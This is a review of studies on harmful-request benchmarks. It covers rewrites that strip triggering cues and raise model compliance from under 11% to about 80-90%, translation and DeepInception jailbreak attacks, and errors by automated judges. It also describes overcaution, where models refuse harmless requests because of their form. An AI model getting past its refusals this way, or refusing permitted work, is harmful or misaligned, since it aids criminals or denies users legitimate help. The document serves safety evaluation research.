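Before testing any models, Golchin and Wetter kept one item from each group of near-duplicates in AdvBench, which left 207 of the 520. They used all 200 of HarmBench's standard items. GPT-5.1 then rewrote every item without the cues, and ten models answered both versions. These are the compliance rates for the originals and the first rewrites:

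| Model | AdvBench, original (%) | AdvBench, rewritten (%) | HarmBench, original (%) | HarmBench, rewritten (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.93 | 82.61 | 11.00 | 78.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.42 | 79.71 | 8.50 | 70.50 |
| Grok 4 | 17.87 | 90.82 | 36.00 | 80.00 |
| GPT-4o | 0.00 | 81.18 | 0.50 | 89.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.14 | 91.79 | 14.00 | 80.50 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.97 | 89.37 | 5.00 | 79.50 |
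| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.35 | 92.27 | 21.50 | 81.00 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.48 | 86.96 | 4.00 | 70.50 |
| Kimi K2 | 0.48 | 85.02 | 4.50 | 78.50 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.00 | 95.65 | 0.50 | 83.00 |
| **Mean** | **3.86** | **87.54** | **10.55** | **79.10** |

Duplicates can't explain the low rates for the AdvBench originals, because the team had already removed them. Compliance also rose outside these two benchmarks. On 288 items from StrongREJECT, which wasn't used to design the rewriting method, mean compliance rose from 3.54% to 88.06%.

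GPT-5.1 also judged the answers. It rated how harmful each answer to a rewrite was relative to the original intent and, separately, whether its details would work in practice. An answer counted as compliance only if it reached at least the middle of both five-point scales. The judge was supposed to give an answer a safer rating if the rewrite had lost the original intent, so lost intent should have lowered the compliance rates for the rewrites.

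The judge rated the originals only for harm, but it also rated the rewrites for practicality. This difference hardly affects the comparison, because the mean rates for the rewrites would be 88.16% and 80.65% without the practicality test.

### How well the judge matched people

Three human experts labelled 100 randomly chosen answers. The judge's labels matched the experts' majority label on 90% of answers for safety (95% interval: 83% to 95%) and 94% for practicality. Golchin and Wetter report that pairs of experts agreed less often, on 82% of answers for safety and 77% for practicality.

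It is easier to agree with a majority of three than with one other person, though. With three readers and two possible labels, 82% average agreement means that the experts were unanimous on 73 answers and split two to one on 27. The average expert therefore matched the majority on 91 of the 100 answers, about as often as the judge did. On practicality, the same calculation gives about 89 for the average expert, so the judge did somewhat better. (Each expert's own vote counts towards the majority, which slightly flatters the experts.)

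Golchin and Wetter give no kappa because one label was much more common than the other. They don't publish how many answers got each label. If 85 of the 100 answers were unsafe, a judge that called everything unsafe would have agreed with the majority 85% of the time.

The experts read answers to check the judge, and the paper doesn't report how many rewrites kept the original intent. The results do give a rough lower limit on how many stayed close enough to the original for an answer to be useful to the criminal. Gemini 2.5 Flash gave compliant answers to 198 of the 207 AdvBench rewrites, so the limit is 198 if the judge was right about those answers. For HarmBench, GPT-4o had the highest rate, with 178 of 200. These figures can include enabling rewrites, so the share that kept the intent may be lower.

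### Did the missing cues cause the rise?

Golchin and Wetter conclude that models refuse mainly because of triggering cues, and that benchmarks full of such cues overestimate safety. Harmless rewrites could also explain some of the rise in answers judged harmful, but hardly all of it. If the models were as cautious as before about requests that were still harmful, about 87% of the AdvBench rewrites and 77% of the HarmBench rewrites would have to be harmless, and the judge would have to have labeled nearly all the answers to them as harmful. If 13% of the items were invalid and the judge wrongly labeled the answer to every one as harmful, the rates on the remaining items would still be about 86% for AdvBench and 76% for HarmBench.

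A more serious possibility is that many of the rewrites are only enabling, meaning that an answer would help a criminal but the request itself wouldn't make a reader suspect a crime. The rewrites are meant to imply the harmful intent, but the judge was told what that intent was, so it could have missed that the text didn't imply it. Compliance with such a request doesn't show that the model overlooked harmful intent, since the text may not have contained enough evidence of it. Readers who hadn't seen the originals could have identified which rewrites implied the intent and which were only enabling.

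GPT-5.1 rewrote the tasks and judged the answers with access to the original intent, so self-judging and hindsight could also bias the results here.

The rewriting also changed other features of the requests, so even a perfect check of intent wouldn't prove that the missing cues caused the rise. A team could test this by making the other changes but leaving the cues in. Testing harmless requests in the same style would also help, because if models answer everything in that style, their compliance is weak evidence of how they recognise harm.

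The study gives good evidence that a low compliance rate on the original wording doesn't carry over to other wordings. The evidence that vocabulary alone explains the difference is weaker. The suggestion that developers' internal tests and safety training probably rely on the same cues has the weakest support. Golchin and Wetter infer this mainly because a method based only on public datasets worked on every model they tried, but enabling rewrites could produce the same result. They add that developers had described these models as reasonably safe, though developers may have tested for different harms or accepted some failures.

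### Five wordings of 370 requests

Zhou and colleagues found that wording had a much smaller effect. They took 370 harmful requests from AdvBench and HarmBench and turned each into a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of English and Chinese, and an indirect question. DeepSeek-V3 wrote the indirect questions, and machine translation produced the rest. Using machine translation avoided the common problem of the rewriting tool refusing to handle harmful text. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judged the answers of five models, with the original request as a reference.

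| Model | Compliance, original wording (%) | Compliance, four other wordings (%) | Complied with at least one wording (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6 | 7.3–13.5 | 16.8 |
| GPT-4o | 5.4 | 4.3–7.0 | 12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1 | 10.8–15.1 | 20.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9 | 6.5–14.3 | 27.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9 | 6.8–20.0 | 25.1 |

No wording was consistently more dangerous than the others. Six of the 20 comparisons with the original wording showed a statistically significant difference, and in five of those compliance fell. In the sixth, GPT-4o mini complied more often with the Chinese translations. But the models failed on different requests in different wordings, so a test with one wording missed many failures. Between 5% and 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the original wording and an unsafe one in at least one other.

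More attempts give a model more chances to fail, even by accident. To measure this effect, the team sent the original wording to two of the models five times, with randomness in the answers set as low as possible. The wording of the answers often changed, but none of the 370 safety labels changed for either model. The extra failures in those two models therefore came from the changes to the wording of the tasks.

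The team also used Claude to check whether each rewrite kept the original intent. The check was passed by 94.1% of the mixed-language versions, 93.8% of the translations, 91.9% of the paraphrases and only 82.4% of the indirect questions. Counting only the rewrites that passed lowered the share of requests with at least one unsafe answer from 27.8% to 25.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but did not change it for GPT-4o mini or DeepSeek-V3.

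One reason for the small change is that Claude scored the answers against the original request. If a rewrite was no longer harmful, Claude would usually have labelled the answer safe, so removing that rewrite couldn't lower the rate much. However, Claude also judged the rewrites' intent. A person labelled 185 answers to check Claude's scoring, but this didn't test its judgements of the rewrites. Zhou and colleagues therefore call the 82.4% approximate.

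Questions that lose their harmful intent when rewritten can also make a model look more cautious than it is. DeepSeek-V3's compliance fell from 18.9% on the original requests to 6.8% on the indirect questions. If the 17.6% of questions that had lost their intent always counted as safe, its compliance on the rest was 6.8 / 0.824, or about 8.3%. Lost intent would then explain only a small part of the fall. It could explain much more if it mainly affected requests that DeepSeek-V3 had answered in their original form.

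Both studies tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their compliance was at least 79% on Golchin and Wetter's rewrites and at most about 15% in every wording that Zhou and colleagues tried. Unfamiliar wording alone is not enough to make these models comply. The difference fits the theory about triggering cues, because a translation of "steal" still means "steal", but it also fits the alternatives, because a translation leaves most other features of a request unchanged.

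The studies also set different limits on answer length. Zhou and colleagues cut answers off at 256 tokens, or about 200 words, which may have hidden some harmful details, while Golchin and Wetter allowed 4,096 tokens. Even with the original wording, Gemini 2.5 Flash complied with 15.1% of the tasks in one study and 0% to 0.5% in the other, although both studies took the tasks from the same two benchmarks. The choice of items and the standard for an unsafe answer probably both contributed to this gap.

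### Mistakes in judging the answers

A benchmark with no invalid items can still give a badly wrong score if the judge grades the answers incorrectly. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight published attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests. They scored the answers with a search for refusal phrases, a trained classifier, and the model Qwen3-30B, which applied StrongREJECT's criteria.

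| Test | Refusal phrases | Classifier | Qwen3-30B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attacks that translate the request | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| DeepInception, another attack | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |
| Unchanged requests, 100 attempts each (one model) | 100% | 80% | 50% |

The translation attacks ranked first of the eight attacks under two of the scoring methods and last under the third. The team read 50 answers from the model Vicuna and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal, so a search for refusal phrases counts it as a successful attack. The classifier gave higher scores than Qwen3-30B to the translation attacks and lower scores to DeepInception, so neither is consistently stricter than the other.

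In the last row, a request counted as answered if at least one of 100 attempts succeeded. This gives the model more chances to fail, but also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe answers, independently each time, has a 63% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰) of flagging at least one of 100 safe answers. The team read the answers themselves and informally estimated a rate of about 42%, close to Qwen3-30B's 50%. Nobody validated Qwen3-30B on these answers, so its 2.7% for the translation attacks is also uncertain.

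For *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, a large industry benchmark, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) tested eight open models with 264 prompts in 11 categories of harm, both in plain form and combined with attacks. They implemented 12 attacks but excluded one, from the category "Content Framing & Deception", from the results because they discovered a limitation of the automated evaluator, which they don't explain.

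The 11 remaining attacks raised the share of unsafe answers from 11.08% to an average of 18.65%. With the excluded attack weighted equally, that average could have been anywhere from 17% to 25%. Leaving it out was better than publishing a number the team didn't trust, but the average no longer covers a kind of attack that the benchmark was meant to include.

The evaluator also made many mistakes on answers that people had labelled, missing 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagging 37.9% of the safe ones. These error rates can't hold for the benchmark as a whole. If the evaluator flagged 37.9% of all safe answers, it would report an unsafe share of at least 37.9% even for a model that gave no unsafe answers, about twice the 18.65% it reported under attack. With these error rates, the Rogan–Gladen correction would give an unsafe share of −42%.

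The labelled answers must therefore have been harder to judge, or different in some other way. They came from 15 prompts, 10 attacks and 12 models, and one person labelled all but 40 of the 859. Maple and colleagues advise against treating their absolute rates as precise, but consider the evaluator stable enough for comparing models. Such comparisons are reasonable if the evaluator makes similar mistakes on every model's answers, but they acknowledge it may not.

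Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6 gave fewer unsafe answers to prompts altered by an attack than to the plain prompts. They may have failed to interpret some of the altered prompts, or the evaluator may have failed to interpret their answers. They may also have refused because of the attack's form, whatever the request was. A model that does this would also refuse harmless requests in the same form and still get credit for safety.

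### Using response patterns to find bad items

Answers from several models can also help show whether a prompt could lead to real harm. To choose the 264 prompts, Maple and colleagues ran about 12,000 candidates on 12 models. They kept a prompt only if the evaluator judged at least two of the 12 answers unsafe, taking this as a sign of potential harm. They then took the 75 remaining prompts in each category with the highest number of safe answers, and two people selected the final 24 from each category.

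The evaluator's mistakes weaken the first step. If it wrongly flagged 10% of safe answers, and its mistakes were independent, about 34% of completely harmless prompts would get at least two flags. The two reviewers, who looked for a clear harmful purpose, probably did more to keep out invalid items.

Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, used response patterns to ask whether HarmBench measures a single attribute. They analysed the results of 81 models on 398 items with item response theory, a method that psychologists developed for school and aptitude tests. In its simplest form here, the probability that a model passes an item is

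P(pass) = σ(a × (θ − b))

where θ is the model's general tendency to refuse harmful requests, b is now the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply the item separates cautious models from less cautious ones, and σ is a function that turns any number into a probability. If one tendency explains the results, a single θ for each model should predict its passes and failures well.

A single score (θ) predicted the results less well than separate scores for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text. When the team tested predictions on a hidden fifth of the results, the best statistical model with a single θ had a log-loss of 0.322, compared with 0.258 for one with separate scores (lower is better). The copyright items differed most from the others. AI models that refused direct requests also tended to refuse requests in context (a correlation of 0.79),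 but refusing copyright requests was less strongly correlated with either (0.45 and 0.60).

Stewart and colleagues suggest that success on the copyright items depends mostly on whether a model has memorised the text. A model that can't recite a song may pass without detecting any reason to refuse. Copyright items make up a quarter of the set, so they considerably affect the total.

The single score also distorted comparisons between developers. When the team compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with the same overall score, 13 items favoured one developer's models more than chance would explain. When they matched the models separately on each of the three types of request, only one such item remained. Some of the apparent differences on individual items may come from combining several kinds of behaviour in one score. Real differences are also possible, because the comparison included only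 21 OpenAI and 11 Anthropic models and the matching can hide some effects.

None of this shows whether a HarmBench item is harmful. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, looked directly for items with wrong labels. They collected 114 models' answers to nearly 21,000 questions from seven benchmarks, some of which have safety sections. The questions have fixed answer options, one of which the benchmark labels as correct. The formula they used has a floor and a ceiling:

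P(match) = c + (d − c) × σ(a × (θ − b))

Here θ is a model's general ability, c is the chance that a very weak model picks the labelled answer, and d is the chance that an extremely strong one does. On a good question, d should be close to 1. If stronger models pick the labelled answer less often, the label may be wrong. For each question, Land and Bikel fitted the curve once with d = 1 and once with d = 0, and flagged the question if d = 0 fitted better.

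GPT-5.4 judged that 95% of the 200 questions with the strongest signal had wrong labels. It also judged that 81% of all 874 flagged questions had a wrong label or no clear best answer, compared with 3% of the others. GPT-5.4 weighed the opinions of several strong models before deciding, so if strong models share a mistake, the method can flag a correct label and GPT-5.4 can then wrongly confirm the flag.

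Many of the wrong labels came from mechanical rules for building a benchmark or from older datasets with uncorrected errors. Land and Bikel also found that one reward model (a model that scores other models' answers during training) agreed with 78% of the suspected wrong labels, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen some of the questions in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to the benchmark.

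This method would be difficult to apply to harmful-task benchmarks because, if every model answers a harmless rewrite, there is no disagreement between models to analyse. Land and Bikel exclude questions with unanimous answers from their main analysis but separately examine those on which every model contradicts the label. A team could likewise have people review every item that all models answered, since each is either a harmless request or an unusually widespread failure to refuse.

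Overcautious models make invalid items harder to detect. They refuse many harmful requests, so the analysis ranks them among the safest. If they also refuse a harmless rewrite that other models answer, the item appears to separate safe models from unsafe ones, as a valid item would. To find such items, a team could run harmless controls on the same models and have people read any item whose refusal pattern is closer to that of the controls than to that of the other benchmark items.
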